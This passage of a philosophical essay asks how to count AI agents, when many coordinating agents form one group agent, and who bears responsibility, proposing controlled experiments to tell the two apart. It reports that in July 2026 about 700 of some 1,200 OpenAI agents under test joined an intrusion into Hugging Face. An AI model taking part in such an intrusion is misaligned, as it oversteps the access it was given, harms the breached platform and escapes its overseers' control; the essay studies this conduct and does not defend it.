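Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025) think it is a mistake to treat large AI models as agents with wants of their own. They argue that the models are better understood as social technologies, like markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A language model condenses a huge amount of human writing, much as a tax form reduces a family's circumstances to a few numbers.

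The comparison to a market price works well for a model that only answers questions. It is less convincing for an agent that uses a model to pursue a task, checks the results and changes its plan. Such an agent can sometimes change its rule when the rule stops working, which a market price doesn't do. Both descriptions may be right about different parts of the same system, just as a bakery chain can be an agent and still rely on market prices to make decisions.

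Evans seems to leave room for this. In the later article, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas say that a corporation acts with a collective agency that no member fully controls, and they expect something similar among billions of people and AI agents. Someone could accept that a model is a social technology and still think that a group of agents built on it might form another agent.

### How many AI agents are there?

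To decide whether many agents have become one, we first have to know how many there were. Counting people is usually easy because each person has one body, one set of memories and one continuous life. With AI systems, counting by body, by memories or by continuous life can give different answers.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it responds. Suppose a company runs one set of weights on 100 servers, and each server handles 50 conversations at once. We could count one model, 100 running copies or 5,000 conversations. If an agent in one conversation launches four helpers, we could count 5,004 agents. The word "instance" is ambiguous because people use it for both a running copy and a separate conversation.

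Copying makes it harder to say what counts as one agent. Evans and colleagues describe agents that split into two versions, give the versions separate tasks and later combine the results. Suppose an agent promises to keep a user's data private and then splits. Both versions remember making the promise, but only one agent made it. If they later merge, the resulting agent may remember doing two things at the same time. Strawberry plants pose a milder version of this problem, because they send out runners that take root, and what looks like twenty plants may be one that has spread.

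The most useful way to count agents depends on the question. To predict whether agents will make the same mistakes, it makes sense to count sets of weights, because copies share their training. Separate conversations matter more for questions about what an agent knows or has promised. An operator who needs to shut a system down has to find every running copy. If 5,000 agents agree, that might be a broad consensus or one model's opinion repeated 5,000 times.

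### One agent or many acting alike?

In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test took part in one intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The number of agents involved doesn't show that they formed a single agent. Everyone on a street may open an umbrella at once when it starts to rain, even though each person would have done so alone.

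*The Hermon Moment* (2026) takes a position between these extremes. It argues that an investigator can't explain what one of the agents did from its original task alone, but also has to know what the others had committed themselves to and how they had divided the work. This makes the agents more like a team than a crowd of people who each open an umbrella when it rains. But a team need not be an agent in its own right, and the paper doesn't claim that the agents met every condition for corporate agency, which philosophers generally think requires much more than coordination.

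Researchers could investigate such cases with controlled, harmless tasks, first running the same agents with no contact between them. If most agents still did the same thing, their shared training would probably be enough to explain it. Researchers could then let the agents communicate and remove those doing an essential job. Separate agents would tend to carry on as before, while members of an organised group would take over that job.

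Filling a gap isn't conclusive, because separate agents that happen to share a goal might do it too. A better test would copy the committee's dilemma by giving the agents different evidence, so that most would reject a plan on their own but their agreed procedure would approve it. If they carried out the plan and made later decisions consistent with it, we would have good evidence that the group's view was guiding them. If each went back to its own opinion right after the vote, calling them a group agent would add little.

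Researchers could also compare the predictions of two models, one that treats the group as a single agent with one aim and another that treats the members as separate agents responding to one another. The group model would be justified if it predicted the effects of new changes as well as the other model did, with far less detail. Jørgensen and colleagues compared their group model only with a forecast of no change, which is much easier to beat. Their results also suggest that whether a group counts as an agent may be a matter of degree, since some voting rules made countries behave more like single agents than others did.

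### Who is responsible?

Even if a group of AI systems is an agent, it may not be responsible for what it does. A bacterium is an agent by Barandiaran's conditions, but nobody blames it for an infection. According to Tomczyk, many philosophers think responsibility requires the ability to reason about one's motives and choose between actions. *The Hermon Moment* similarly warns against concluding that an AI system is responsible just because it acts autonomously.

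List and Pettit count among their main aims determining whether groups can be responsible, and the drug committee shows why this matters. Suppose the committee votes only on P and Q, approves the drug, and patients are harmed. Ben can say he thought the drug was unsafe, and Cleo can say she thought it didn't work. Ana believed in the drug but couldn't have approved it alone. It makes sense to hold the committee responsible because it made the decision, though all three members also share responsibility for agreeing to the procedure.

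We can hold a firm responsible in practice because it has legal standing, money to pay compensation and managers who can change its rules. Anthropic's team of AI research agents has no money and stops existing when its task ends, so blaming it would compensate nobody. The people who built such a team, chose its permissions and were supposed to supervise it are still the obvious ones to hold responsible, and calling the team a group agent shouldn't let them shift the blame to it.

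The distinction still matters for preventing a repeat. If many agents did the same harmful thing because they shared the same training, the developer needs to change the model. If the harm arose from how they divided tasks and committed to a plan, a safer model may not be enough, and the developer also has to change how the agents can organise. Removing a ringleader might achieve little in either case. *The Hermon Moment* warns that investigators may single out a visible leader who wasn't the main cause of the group's actions.
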